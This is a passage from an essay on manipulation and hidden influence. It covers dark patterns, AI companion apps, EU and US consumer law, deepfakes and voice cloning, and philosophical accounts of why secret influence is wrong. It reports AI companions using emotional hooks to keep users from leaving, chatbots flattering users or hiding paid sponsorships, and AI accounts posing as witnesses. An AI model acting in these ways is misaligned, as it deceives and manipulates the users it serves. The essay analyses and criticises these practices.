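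But their own data cast doubt on the idea that the hook goes unnoticed, since participants rated all five tactics, including the hook, as more manipulative than the neutral goodbye. They apparently saw something manipulative in the hook and didn't much mind, perhaps because it was polite and promised them something. Whether they should mind depends partly on whether the companion had something worth hearing. If it did, the hook was a tease of the sort friends use on one another, but if it would have made something up once the user stayed, the promise was a deception.

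Shi and colleagues studied whether people recognise dark patterns in a wider range of conversations with language models. They define these patterns by their effect on users, whether or not anyone intended it, and sort them into eleven kinds. They showed 34 participants a scenario for each kind, with one manipulative reply and one neutral one. Participants readily objected when a chatbot claimed false authority, pressed for private information or seemed to have something to sell. They often missed flattery, politeness and long-windedness, which resemble normal chatbot behaviour, especially when they were concentrating on a task or doubted their own judgement.

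Some participants recognised a tactic and excused it. A few preferred the manipulative reply because they found it comforting, convenient or entertaining. Someone who knows they are hearing flattery and enjoys it is much like the magician's audience, but that doesn't excuse flattering a person who takes it for an honest opinion. The study had too few participants to show how often people miss such tactics. People probably miss them more often outside the study, where they have no neutral reply to compare.

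### The argument that every design steers

Designers can argue, as supporters of nudges do, that some steering is unavoidable. A box has to start out either ticked or empty. For speech, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation gives the example of a doctor who must describe an operation by either its survival rate or its fatality rate. If the doctor gives both, one has to come first. An AI companion also has to respond somehow when a user says goodbye. Designers can then argue that companies can't be at fault for steering, and may as well steer towards what they sell.

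The entry answers with the example of a crowded train, where the fact that bumping is unavoidable doesn't excuse Jones for pushing his rival out of the door. Most dark patterns resemble the push. A cancellation page needs some layout, but a company doesn't have to ask six times whether the customer is sure or put an insult on the button for refusing. Similarly, the companion had to say something when the user left, but it could have just said "goodbye".

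The defence is stronger where a company has to choose. Passengers on a train can try not to push anyone, but a designer who knows that most people leave a box as they find it can't avoid knowingly steering them, whether the box starts ticked or empty. A rule against steering on purpose is therefore not much help to the designer.

Designers can still have better or worse reasons for their choice. They can set the box to whatever most users would choose if asked, or give the question no preset answer and make people choose. A company that tests several versions and keeps the one that sells the most unwanted warranties also had to choose a version, but that doesn't explain why it chose that one.

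The train example removes an excuse for deliberate steering, but it doesn't show that such steering is wrong. Jones did wrong because he made his rival late for a job interview. An electricity company that preselects its cheapest tariff steers its customers just as deliberately, and few of them would object. An objection to a particular design therefore needs some other basis, such as that the design hides a fact, makes refusing needlessly hard, or leads people to choices they regret.

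### What the law prohibits

In the largest American case, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Amazon of enrolling millions of people in Prime, its paid membership, without their clear consent, and of making it hard to leave. According to the FTC's complaint, cancelling took at least six clicks across four pages with fifteen options. Amazon's staff called the process "Iliad", after Homer's long epic about the Trojan War. In September 2025, days into the trial, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion without admitting wrongdoing. Of that, $1.5 billion was for refunds to an estimated 35 million customers.

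The settlement requires Amazon to state Prime's terms clearly, make cancelling easy and provide a clear button for declining. The FTC said that Amazon could no longer use a button that read "No, I don't want Free Shipping". The settlement therefore covers openly shaming customers for declining, as well as hiding facts and making it hard to cancel.

European law also covers open influence. Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act bars online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or that otherwise materially distort or impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. The article mentions three practices on which the European Commission may issue guidance, all of which a company can do openly: giving some choices more prominence than others, repeatedly asking people to make a choice they have already made (nagging), and making a service harder to leave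 than to join.

The Commission has also used the article against straightforward deception. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for several breaches of the Act, including its use of the blue check mark, which suggested that X had verified who was behind an account when anyone could buy the mark.

Article 25 leaves large gaps. It applies only to online platforms, and it exempts practices that fall under the EU's existing consumer and data protection rules, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). It doesn't cover a shop that sells only its own goods, and it most likely doesn't cover a companion app in which each user talks privately to a model.

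On 11 November 2026, the Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act to close these gaps. Its Article 10 uses similar wording to Article 25 but covers every trader with an online interface. The proposal also blacklists designs that would be unfair in all circumstances, and the Commission could extend the list without new legislation. In cases it handles itself, the Commission could fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover. Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026) lists fake notifications and free trials that quietly become paid subscriptions among the designs the Act would ban. Both mislead people about a fact, but the general prohibition in Article 10 is not limited to designs that do so.

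For companion apps, a less noticed clause may matter more. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that the proposal counts continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision", the kind of consumer choice that the law on unfair practices protects. A companion that begs someone to stay is trying to change that decision, even though it isn't asking for money. Article 10 also covers interfaces that are "likely" to manipulate, so regulators might not have to prove that anyone at the company intended the begging. They would still have to persuade a court that a chatbot's reply is part of how a company designs or operates its interface.

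The Commission's impact assessment estimates that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion in consumer harm a year. This includes the value of lost time, which is most of the harm caused by nagging. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, welcomes the new prohibitions on behalf of the campaign group European Digital Rights, but argues that the proposal still leaves too much of the work to users. Sibony and colleagues object that the Commission could update only the digital part of the blacklist, although shops invent unfair practices offline too.

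The European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to agree on the text, and the rules would apply only 12 months after the Act enters into force. Until then, the main legal constraint in Europe on AI companions that plead with users not to leave is a 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices.

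## Deepfakes and the hidden source

Users of a companion app know that it is software and can find out which company runs it, but people watching a deepfake usually don't know that someone fabricated the clip, let alone who did it or why.

Deepfakes persuade people the same way real recordings do. People believe recordings because cameras and microphones normally pick up whatever is in front of them, regardless of what the person holding them thinks. When a stranger writes that a mayor took a bribe, readers wonder who the stranger is and what they have against the mayor, but if the stranger posts a video of the mayor admitting it, most viewers think only about the mayor. The AI accounts that posed as witnesses on r/ChangeMyView still needed readers to take a supposed witness's word, whereas viewers of a deepfake think they are seeing for themselves.

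### Deceiving people with a copied voice

Suppose a man answers the phone and hears his daughter's voice say that she has crashed a hire car and needs £2,000 at once. A fraudster has cloned her voice from clips she posted online. This is plainly deception, because the man is wrong about who is calling, what has happened and where his money will go, and the fraudster intends him to be. His reasoning is sound, since a father who hears his daughter in trouble should help her. Like the readers who thought the book sponsor was impartial, he starts from a false belief about the source of the message.

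Research on video suggests that looking or listening harder is a poor defence against deepfakes. Hedrih (2024), in *Experiment reveals limited ability to spot deepfakes, even with prior warnings*, describes a British study in which only 21.6 per cent of participants picked out the one deepfake among five videos, compared with the 20 per cent expected from guessing. The review *Can deepfakes manipulate us?* cites research in which people did no better than chance at spotting deepfakes and overestimated their ability.

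Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, report that people's ability to detect deepfakes varies a good deal with the quality of the fake, and that they do worse on a small screen or when they agree with what they hear. In one of their own experiments, run in April 2023, people rated how likely a video was to be fake on a scale from −3 to 3. Those who hadn't been warned couldn't tell a deepfake from a real video with the same script. They rated the deepfake 0.27 on average and the real video 0.33.

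Some fakes fail anyway. In March 2022, weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, a video circulated that seemed to show President Volodymyr Zelensky telling his people to surrender. BBC News covered the episode, and Zelensky dismissed the video as a "childish provocation". Habgood-Coote (2023) notes in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse* that the head sat off-centre on the neck and the face was a different colour from the neck. Zelensky could also answer in public straight away, whereas the father on the phone has to decide alone and in a hurry. His best protection is to hang up and call his daughter's own number.

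### When viewers know the video is fake

A deepfake may not need to deceive anybody to damage its target's reputation. *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (Rini, 2020) quotes a January 2018 request on a Reddit forum for a fake gay sex video of the Chechen leader Ramzan Kadyrov, whom the poster accused of having gay people killed. "Everyone will know it's fake, but his reputation will be done", the poster wrote. Nobody seems to have made the video.

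Such a video would manipulate people without giving them a false belief. Viewers would know that nothing in it happened, and might well guess who had made it and why. But they could still picture it whenever they heard Kadyrov's name, and prejudiced viewers might feel disgust unrelated to anything he had done. The trickery account of manipulation covers this, because the emotion doesn't fit the facts. The covertness thesis doesn't cover it as easily, unless viewers fail to notice that their opinion of him has changed. The person in the video also has a complaint whatever viewers believe, because someone has used his face and body without his consent.

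The poster may have been right about reputations. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes a study in two countries. Participants found altered videos far less believable than genuine ones, but the altered videos still damaged the politicians' reputations.

Clark and Lewandowsky tested the effect of warning people about deepfakes before they watch a video. In the first two experiments, American participants watched a 60-second video, apparently filmed in secret in a bar, in which a fictional local official admitted taking a bribe. In the third, British participants watched a fictional vegan influencer confess to eating meat. Some people saw a real video of an actor, and others saw a deepfake with the same script. Before watching, some read that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake", some read only that deepfakes exist, and others read no warning.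 A control group saw the bribe video with slot machine noise covering the incriminating words.

The researchers then asked participants whether the person was guilty and why. The table shows the share who said yes and cited the video as a reason, in the second experiment (275 people) and the third (223 people).

| What participants saw | Bribe video | Meat-eating video |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfake, no warning | 86.5% | 87.5% |
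| Deepfake, warning that deepfakes exist | 62.5% | – |
| Deepfake, warning that this video is fake | 47.1% | 56.0% |
| Real video, no warning | 89.7% | 83.3% |
| Real video, false warning that it is fake | 65.8% | 78.9% |
| Noise over the confession | 10.4% | – |

The specific warning helped a good deal, but about half of those who saw it still relied on the deepfake. Some of them may have disbelieved the warning, so Clark and Lewandowsky looked separately at warned participants who said afterwards that the video was a deepfake. In the first experiment, 28 of these 52 people still thought Carter guilty because of what he said in it. In the later experiments, 21 of 47 and 15 of 30 did.

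Carter existed only in a story the researchers told, so these people may have judged Carter guilty in the way filmgoers judge a villain guilty while knowing the film is made up. Clark and Lewandowsky admit that they can't rule this out, although nothing in participants' written explanations suggested it. Participants also knew almost nothing else about Carter, whereas voters usually know something about their mayor. The experiments are good evidence that a label doesn't cancel a fake's influence, but they are a poor guide to how much influence would remain in a real election.

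People also seemed to rely more on what they saw in the video than on the warning. In the second experiment, 28 of the 34 people who received the specific warning agreed that the deepfake was fake. Of those 28, 20 pointed to something in the video, such as a visual defect, and only 12 mentioned the warning. Warnings may persuade fewer people as deepfakes improve and lose these defects. Giving viewers more reasons for doubt may not help either. In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, researchers used a fake video of a witness accusing someone of a crime, and found that undermining the witness's credibility didn't make a warning more effective.

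The general warning made people less sure of Carter's guilt, even when they had watched the real confession, but it didn't make them more likely to call a video fake. Clark and Lewandowsky advise against such warnings because they may make people cynical about all videos.

### Recordings as a check on what people say

Rini thinks this kind of distrust is the gravest danger of deepfakes. People learn most of what they know about public events from what others tell them (testimony), and recordings help keep those people honest. Sometimes a recording corrects a false statement directly. In 1974 Richard Nixon denied for months that he had known of the Watergate cover-up, until he had to hand over a tape on which he ordered the CIA to interfere with the investigation. He resigned within weeks. More often, the effect is indirect, because people who know that someone may have filmed an event have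 a reason to describe it accurately. Rini calls recordings an "epistemic backstop" for testimony, and thinks this indirect effect matters more than the direct corrections.

She argues that a recording can check testimony only because it isn't testimony itself. She once saw a painting of a Sicilian temple that didn't match her memory of the place. A photograph settled the matter, showing that the painter had changed the perspective to improve the composition. People who learn about the temple from the painting have to rely on the painter's honesty and skill much more than they would have to rely on a photographer's. If any video might be a deepfake, viewers have to ask who made it and whether they can trust that person. The video then becomes another piece of testimony and can't settle a dispute between witnesses.

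Rini expects this to happen through a series of public disputes. A politician would deny having said something on video, experts would argue for weeks about blinks and lip movements, and people would believe whichever side they already liked. Even those who reached the right answer would be less sure of the next recording.

One objection is that people have known for over a century that photographs can be faked, and they still trust them. Rini replies that video is more gripping than a still picture, and that a faker can now answer a challenge. A second recording from another angle used to be strong evidence that the first was real, but software can now generate that too. When Photoshop made photographs less reliable, people could fall back on audio and video, but Rini told Axios in *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019) that she wasn't sure there was anything left after those.

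### How much a video tells its viewers

In *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020), the philosopher Don Fallis argues that deepfakes reduce the amount of information that videos carry. He uses Brian Skyrms's account, on which a signal carries information about something to the extent that it changes how probable that thing is. A video of a confession is informative if such videos often appear when someone is guilty and rarely when they are innocent. Deepfakes make such videos appear more often when the person is innocent.

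Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 100 of 1,000 mayors have taken bribes. Genuine videos emerge of 20 of them admitting it. Fakers also make videos of some of the 900 honest mayors, and viewers can't tell the fakes from the genuine videos. The last column gives the information in bits, which is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the chance of guilt given the video to the 10 per cent chance without it.

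| Honest mayors with a fake confession | Confession videos in all | Chance that a mayor in one is guilty | Information about guilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 95% | 3.3 bits |
| 20 | 40 | 50% | 2.3 bits |
| 180 | 200 | 10% | 0 bits |

In the last row, one in five honest mayors and one in five corrupt mayors appear in such a video, so a viewer who watches one learns nothing about whether the mayor is guilty. The 20 genuine videos are the same in every row, but they have become worse evidence because other people have made fake ones.

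Viewers can also be wrong about which row they are in. If 20 of the 40 videos are fake, a viewer who thinks fakes are rare will be 95 per cent sure of an accusation that is as likely to be false as true. A viewer who knows the true figure will doubt all 40 videos, which helps the 20 mayors who are corrupt.

Atencia-Linares (2022), in *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, accepts that deepfakes may make false alarms more common but argues that the threat could still be negligible. The example is consistent with this, since a second fake would lower the chance of guilt only from 95 to 91 per cent. The severity of the problem depends on the number of convincing fakes per genuine recording, which probably differs between, say, bribery confessions and footage of floods.

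### Whether trust ever rested on the recording alone

Habgood-Coote objects that Rini has misunderstood why people could trust recordings. He draws on the philosopher Dominic Lopes, who points out that trust in news photography survived even though digital cameras made photographs easy to alter. Lopes attributes this to news organisations treating alteration as unprofessional and punishing it. On this view, people who learn from a news photograph rely on a whole practice of taking, editing and publishing pictures, and on the rules that govern it.

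Much of the history of photography supports this objection. In 1869, after the trial of a photographer who sold portraits with ghosts in them, the *New York World* asked, "Who, henceforth, can trust the accuracy of a photograph?" Two years later, Eugène Appert used actors to stage atrocities by the Paris Commune, pasted the heads of real Communards onto the actors' bodies, and sold the results as genuine. In 1898 the editor of a photography magazine wrote that everybody "fakes". Newspaper photographers later earned more trust, partly by publicly committing to the truth and turning "faker" into an insult. Deepfakes therefore add to the rule-breaking that has always existed in photography, and Habgood-Coote thinks the remedies should be social as well as technical.

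The example of the mayors shows how such a practice could help. Suppose a broadcaster investigates all 40 videos in the second row of the table, airs the 20 genuine ones, and lets one fake through by mistake. Its viewers can again be 95 per cent sure that a video they see is genuine, although the fakes look as convincing as before. Rini could reply that these viewers are now relying on the broadcaster's word, which is the change she predicted. Habgood-Coote suggests that this wouldn't be a disaster, because sources can check one another.

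He seems right about footage that reaches people through a newsroom. The loss is greater for people who have only a recording and no reputation. In 2018 a Japanese reporter accused a senior finance official, Junichi Fukuda, of sexually harassing her during an interview. He denied it, and she released an audio recording from her phone. He said he couldn't tell whether the voice was his, but the public didn't believe him and he soon resigned. If people had trusted the recording no more than her testimony, she would have had only her word against a senior official's. The father who hears a cloned voice on the phone has no newsroom to help him either.

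One of Habgood-Coote's reassurances is out of date. In 2023 he stressed that making a deepfake took a large set of images, skill and considerable computing power. Sorell (2022), in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*, likewise doubted that the technology was well suited to making believable political fakes. By September 2024, Clark and Lewandowsky had made Amelia Palmer's deepfake from a single three-minute video of the actor telling an unrelated story.

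### Calling a real recording fake

Once people know that a recording can have a hidden maker, they can suspect genuine recordings too. In late 2018, Ali Bongo, the president of Gabon, appeared in a video after a stroke and months out of public view. Some opponents called the video a deepfake, and Rini reports that the accusation contributed to a failed coup. The video now seems unlikely to have been fake.

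Politicians can exploit the same doubt. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron use the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit someone caught doing wrong gains by escaping blame with a claim that the evidence is fake. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) measured this benefit in five experiments with 15,287 Americans between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants learned of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians had said something offensive or embarrassing. In four of the experiments, some participants then read a fictional statement in which the politician dismissed the story as false, while the rest read no response. One version of the statement stressed that nobody can know what is true any more, and another blamed political opponents.

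Among people who read written reports, both statements raised support for the politician by about a fifth of a standard deviation, a moderate effect for a single short statement. In the first experiment, 44 per cent of people who read a written report and no response said they wouldn't support the politician, compared with 32 to 34 per cent of those who also read a denial. The denials raised support even among supporters of the other party. In a separate comparison, claiming the report was fake also won more support than apologising.

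The denials mostly failed against video. Schiff and colleagues tested both in two experiments, and only one of the four comparisons showed a gain. That gain came from the statement that blamed opponents, in November 2022, just after an election.

This difference fits Rini's account well. A written report is testimony, so a politician can set their own word against it, but in 2022 most people still seemed to treat video as more than testimony. If deepfakes turn video into testimony, the dividend from denying a video should rise towards the dividend from denying a written report. Convincing fakes have become much easier to make since the 2022 experiment, so it can't show whether this has happened. The false denials didn't reduce people's general trust in the media, at least after a single exposure, which counts against the gloomier predictions.

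### The same clip from two sources

Two pairs of cases help show what difference a hidden source makes. In the first, a comedy programme broadcasts a deepfake of a prime minister boasting about never having paid a train fare. The audience knows that the programme made it for a laugh. Then somebody crops out the programme's logo and posts the clip without comment. The words and pictures are the same, but viewers of the second version don't know that the clip is fake, who made it or why, and some will believe the boast.

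The comedians were honest, but the person who cropped the clip wasn't. *Deepfakes and Dishonesty* (2024) asks which people involved in a deepfake fail to be honest, and the answer isn't always easy. In May 2018 the Flemish Socialist Party posted a deepfake in which Donald Trump urged Belgium to leave environmental treaties. The party said it only wanted to start a conversation, but some commenters seem to have thought the video was real. The party may not have meant to deceive them, but it could have foreseen that some people would believe the video, and it could easily have added a clear label.

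Some fakes are unacceptable as satire even when they are labelled. The clip of the prime minister exaggerates something, perhaps a habit of claiming expenses, and viewers can ask whether the criticism is fair. A labelled sex video of the same prime minister makes no criticism for them to assess.

In the second pair, a woman who has lost her voice to illness phones her brother and asks to borrow £500, using a synthetic copy of her voice made from old recordings. A fraudster with the same software then phones him and makes the same request in the same voice. The brother may not realise in either call that the voice is synthetic. This hardly matters in the first call, because he is right about who wants the money and why, but in the second he is wrong about both. Hiding that a voice is artificial can therefore be much less serious than hiding who is using it.

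The speaker's consent doesn't always protect the listener. Suppose an actor licenses his voice to a publisher for an audiobook, and the publisher advertises the book by making the voice say "I've read this book twice", when the actor has never opened it. He may have agreed to the advertisement and have no complaint, but listeners still hear false testimony from a person they have reason to trust.

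### What Article 50 requires

Under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, those who use an AI system to make a deepfake must "disclose that the content has been artificially generated or manipulated". The article's transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect six days earlier. It delayed the Act's rules on high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring by more than a year but left the rules on deepfakes in place, according to Net Influencer's *The EU AI Act and the Creator Economy* (2026).

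The Omnibus did relax the timetable for a related duty in Article 50, which requires generative AI providers to watermark what their systems produce. The software company Usercentrics reports a four-month grace period, which would run to the beginning of December 2026. Breaches of Article 50 can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Luxembourg business federation FEDIL says nobody has to label content they published before the duties began.

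The maker of a deepfake must label it as artificial, but the label doesn't have to say who made it or why. For evidently satirical, artistic or fictional works, Article 50 allows a disclosure that doesn't spoil the work, so the comedy programme wouldn't have to interrupt its sketch with a warning. A fraudster who clones a daughter's voice will ignore the labelling duty, but if the cloning system adds watermarks, they might help a bank or phone company catch the call.

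The law does more than require disclosure of sexual deepfakes. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the amendment bans AI systems that produce them, as well as systems that produce child sexual abuse material. A label might stop viewers from believing that a sexual deepfake is real, but it would do very little for the person shown in it.

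## What makes secret influence wrong

The woman who phones her brother in a synthetic voice and the fraudster who does the same both hide that the voice is artificial, but only the fraudster wrongs him. An account of why secret influence is wrong should explain differences like this. Philosophers have proposed explanations based on harm, autonomy, disrespect and power, and three cases help test each one.

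In the book promotion, a chatbot recommends a history of Rome because the publisher has paid, and doesn't tell the reader about the payment. In the angry feed, a platform ranks posts by predicted replies, and its users slowly grow colder towards people who vote differently, although nobody at the company intended this or knows about it. In the soup list, a supermarket's app puts low-salt soups at the top for customers over sixty without telling them, although the supermarket earns the same on every soup. Ruth, who has been meaning to eat less salt, picks one of the first soups she sees, and her blood pressure improves.

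### Harm

The simplest argument against hidden influence is that making people worse off for your own benefit is wrong, other things being equal, and hidden influence does this by getting people to spend money or time they would have kept if they had seen what was going on. But hidden influence doesn't always make people worse off, so this argument covers only the cases where it does.

The book promotion often harms readers. Someone who would otherwise have found a better book loses the price of this one and a few evenings. But harm doesn't quite explain what is wrong with the promotion. The sponsor, posing as impartial, recommended its book to all hundred readers, and the book suited thirty of them. It treated all hundred the same way, so it would be odd to say that it wronged only the other seventy. Someone who thinks the wrong lies in the harm could answer that all hundred ran a 70 per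 cent risk of getting a bad book. That is a fair answer, but it doesn't explain what is wrong when the sponsored book is the one an honest adviser would have picked.

The legal scholar Ryan Calo has a more careful version, which Susser and colleagues discuss. He thinks digital influence should worry us when it comes with "divergent interests", meaning that what is good for the influencer may be bad for the user. This explains why a paid recommendation is worrying before anyone knows how it turned out. But by this test, the friends who secretly posted articles about calories did nothing wrong, since they wanted what you wanted. Susser and colleagues think those friends still did you some harm.

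Harm doesn't depend on anyone's intentions, so this explanation can cover the angry feed. Growing colder towards your neighbours is a small loss. But something can harm people without wronging them, as bad weather does. The feed's users have a complaint only if somebody failed in a duty, for example if the company could have checked how its ranking affected people and didn't bother.

Ruth is better off, so if only harm made influence wrong, the supermarket would have no moral reason at all to tell her about the list. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation, few philosophers, if any, defend the view that only harm makes influence wrong. People still argue about whether a nudge is wrongfully manipulative after they agree that it benefits its targets, so they must think that something besides harm matters.

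Shafir (2015), in *Manipulated as a Way of Life*, defends manipulating people for their own good. He argues that manipulation is unavoidable, and that if well-meaning people refuse to use it, they leave everyone to be manipulated by people with worse intentions. He also thinks it is more respectful to be sceptical about how well people deliberate. Some soup has to come first in the app's list, and if it isn't chosen for health, it may be chosen because a soup company paid. That is a good reason to put the low-salt soups first, but not to keep quiet about it, since the app could print "lower salt first" above the list. To defend the secrecy, Shafir would have to show that the list works only if Ruth doesn't know how it is ordered.

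### Autonomy

Susser and colleagues think that losses of money and well-being follow from a deeper harm to autonomy. Autonomy requires that people can think through their options and act for reasons they accept as their own. Someone who can't see what is influencing a decision can't take that influence into account, and so can't fully own the decision. Hidden influence therefore harms people even when it leads them to choose well.

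This doesn't require people to examine every choice. They only need to be able to give a roughly correct account of why they acted if someone asks. The reader in the book promotion can't do this, because she will wrongly say that the chatbot thought the book would suit her. Susser and colleagues compare advertisements disguised as ordinary content to a Trojan horse, because people don't examine them as cautiously as they examine advertising. Readers don't apply that caution to a paid recommendation inside an answer either. On this view, the recommendation harms even a reader who would have bought the book anyway, because it interfered with how she decided.

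Susser and colleagues apply the argument to beneficial influence too. If a bad habit you had fought all your life disappeared overnight, you would be glad, but you might also be confused and suspicious. They quote the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who wants to choose the furniture for his own apartment even though a decorator might do it better. Ruth thinks she is finally keeping a resolution on her own, but the app is partly responsible. Susser and colleagues would count this as a harm to her, though the benefit perhaps justifies it.

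The harm may not come from failing to see the influence, though. Suppose the app had listed its soups alphabetically and the low-salt ones happened to come first. Ruth would have picked the same tin and known just as little about why she noticed it, but nobody would say that the alphabetical order had undermined her autonomy. Susser and colleagues distinguish manipulation from background social influences partly because manipulators target individual choosers. They also say that people would feel estranged from their choices if they learned that someone was secretly driving them towards a result. This seems right, but it makes the presence of another person matter as much as the secrecy.

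The angry feed is a problem for this argument because its users can't see why they have grown colder, yet nobody was trying to make them so. If autonomy needs protection only from people who mean to steer, the argument doesn't cover the feed's side effect. Protecting autonomy from every unseen influence would cover it, but would also make the alphabet a threat.

Hidden influence can also seem to support autonomy. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tonya has freely decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into sticking to her decision. He might do it by mentioning, as if by chance, the restaurant where her partner once humiliated her. If manipulation is wrong only when it undermines autonomy, Irving seems to have done nothing wrong. Yet it would have been better to remind her openly of her decision.

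One reply is that Irving undermined Tonya's autonomy for a time but strengthened it overall. An open reminder would have been better because it would have avoided the temporary loss, but if it would have failed, the overall gain means he could still be right to act as he did. This reply fits the case well, but it assumes that a larger gain in autonomy later can outweigh a small loss now. By that reasoning, a teacher may trick a student into taking a course that will open up new careers. Some philosophers would object that nobody may undermine a person's autonomy, even to give them more of it.

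The philosopher Sarah Buss doubts that autonomy has much to do with why manipulation is wrong. She argues that manipulators don't take away their targets' ability to choose, and usually depend on it. She also argues that an autonomous person wouldn't reject all manipulation, since romantic love often involves a good deal of it. The reader in the book promotion did make a choice and could have refused. But she was trying to find a good book, and a false belief about her adviser made her worse at it, which is one kind of loss of autonomy. Courtship seems different because both people usually know that the other is trying to make a good impression.

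### Disrespect and missing consent

If it matters that another person is behind the influence, the wrong may lie in how that person treats the person being influenced. This argument assumes that people, who can weigh reasons and refuse what others want of them, are entitled to the chance to do both. Hidden influencers deny them that chance by influencing them without their knowledge. On this view, they wrong people even if the influence does good or fails.

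The philosopher Claudia Mills says that manipulators treat reasons as "causal levers", so a bad reason may serve them as well as a good one. Susser and colleagues draw on Immanuel Kant's view that people have a dignity and not a price, and suggest that manipulators treat people as if they had only a price.

This explains why people may object to secret influence even when it fails, which harm and autonomy don't easily explain. If the reader ignores the paid recommendation and buys the book she already had in mind, she has lost nothing and made her own decision. She may still be indignant if she later finds out about the payment, as she might be if she learned that a lodger had read her diary, even if nothing came of it. Susser and colleagues likewise hold that manipulative practices are a cause for concern even if they don't always succeed.

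Respecting people makes more sense as giving them a chance to object than as offering them only unemotional argument. Someone who sees a charity's photograph of a flooded village knows what it is for and can turn the page, but the reader can't object to a payment she doesn't know about. If respect allowed only argument, the charity couldn't show the photograph. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry warns that a strictly Kantian account may lead to this conclusion.

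Massimo Renzo's version of the argument also applies to the soup list, even though Ruth already wanted to eat less salt. He says that manipulators serve their own ends by using another person's ability to decide. He argues that people who secretly steer you towards your own goal still impose an end on you, which is that you reach it. They don't treat you as free to choose whether and how to pursue the goal.

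How much Ruth can complain depends partly on how easily the supermarket could have asked her. Friends planning a surprise party can't ask the guest without spoiling the surprise, but the app could have asked Ruth when she opened it. She would almost certainly have said yes, which makes the wrong very small but also makes it hard to see why the supermarket didn't ask.

What counts as disrespect also varies with the relationship. The philosopher Patricia Greenspan suggests that manipulation, when it is wrong, violates the terms of the relationship. A chess player who hides a plan does not disrespect the opponent, but a chess teacher who secretly holds a pupil back to prolong the lessons does disrespect the pupil.

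In the case of the angry feed, users have nobody whose attitude they could resent. *Introduction and overview of chapters*, which opens Jongepier and Klenk's collection, observes that people typically respond to online manipulation with confusion, powerlessness or indifference, rather than the anger or disappointment they feel towards human manipulators. Fatigue probably explains some of this, but people might well respond the same way if nobody had been thinking about them at all. Users could reasonably resent the company's policy of rearranging what millions of people read and keeping whatever brings them back, without finding out what else it does to them. But this is disrespect towards users in general rather than towards any particular person.

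### Power

Some political philosophers argue that the more serious problem with automated influence, such as targeted advertising, is structural, meaning that it concerns how society distributes power rather than what one party did to another. In their view, manipulation wrongs a person more gravely when it is more likely to succeed and when it leads to a worse choice. Any one advertisement will probably fail, it usually concerns which product to buy, and one changed vote hardly ever decides an election, so few individuals can say that automated influence has gravely wronged them. But small chances spread over millions of people add up to large effects, and a few companies control these effects without having to answer for them.

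A successful manipulation may be less wrong if it was unlikely to succeed, even though the victim loses just as much. Suppose someone sends the same manipulative message to a thousand people, expecting five of them to give in. The sender did the same thing to everyone at the same odds, so the 995 who resisted have a complaint only slightly weaker than that of the five who gave in. If those five had as grave a complaint as the victim of a manipulation that was almost certain to work, the 995 would have a grave complaint too, which is hard to believe about people who merely deleted a message. This argument assumes, however, that luck makes little difference to how badly someone is wronged, and many people would reject that assumption if the five lost their savings.

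In the experiment with sponsored books, a chatbot that argued for them roughly tripled the share of people who chose one. The claim that automated influence is weak came mainly from research on targeted advertising, and it is also out of date. Users therefore have a more serious complaint against a hidden sponsor in a conversation than against most banner advertisements.

The company's power is the most convincing explanation of why the angry feed is wrong. A single user who has grown slightly colder has little to complain about. But if a whole country has grown colder, and one company could reverse this by changing a few numbers, citizens have good reason to object that the company has too much control over them. Susser and colleagues add that democratic institutions exist to register decisions that citizens have made for themselves. Suspicion of influence can also do damage. People who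 believe that an algorithm controls their opponents' opinions will see less point in arguing with those opponents, even if they overestimate the algorithm's effect. Outsiders lack the data to correct such overestimates.

Scale matters in the other cases too. Hardly anyone will mind if a corner shop quietly moves its low-salt soup to the front, but if one app decides which food half the country sees first, even people who are happy to eat less salt may ask who gave it that authority. A publisher that must pay the dominant chatbot or be left out of its answers also has a complaint, even if every reader likes the books. But power doesn't explain the reader's own complaint, because a tiny bookshop with no influence over anyone else can still wrong her by hiding a payment.

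Differences in power can also make secret influence easier to excuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry quotes Greenspan's remark that people often recommend manipulation as a strategy for women in a world where they can't act openly to achieve their ends. It also cites the nursing professor Len Bowers, who suggests that manipulation by prisoners can be a quiet way of fighting back. Suppose a husband controls all the family's money, and his wife lets him think it was his idea for her to take a job. She bypasses his judgement as deliberately as an advertiser would, and he might feel insulted if he knew. Most people would still blame her less than a company that did the same to him.

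### Absolute, pro tanto or presumptive

If manipulation is wrong no matter what is at stake, an interrogator mustn't manipulate a captured terrorist even to find a bomb. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation compares this position to Kant's notorious view that lying is always wrong, and finds both unappealing.

If manipulation is instead pro tanto wrong, or only presumptively wrong, the interrogator may go ahead. But only the pro tanto view always leaves a moral reason to prefer honest means if they would work. The entry suggests that the most plausible view may combine the two, so that manipulation is pro tanto wrong unless the setting cancels the presumption against it. Marcia Baron has defended a view of this kind.

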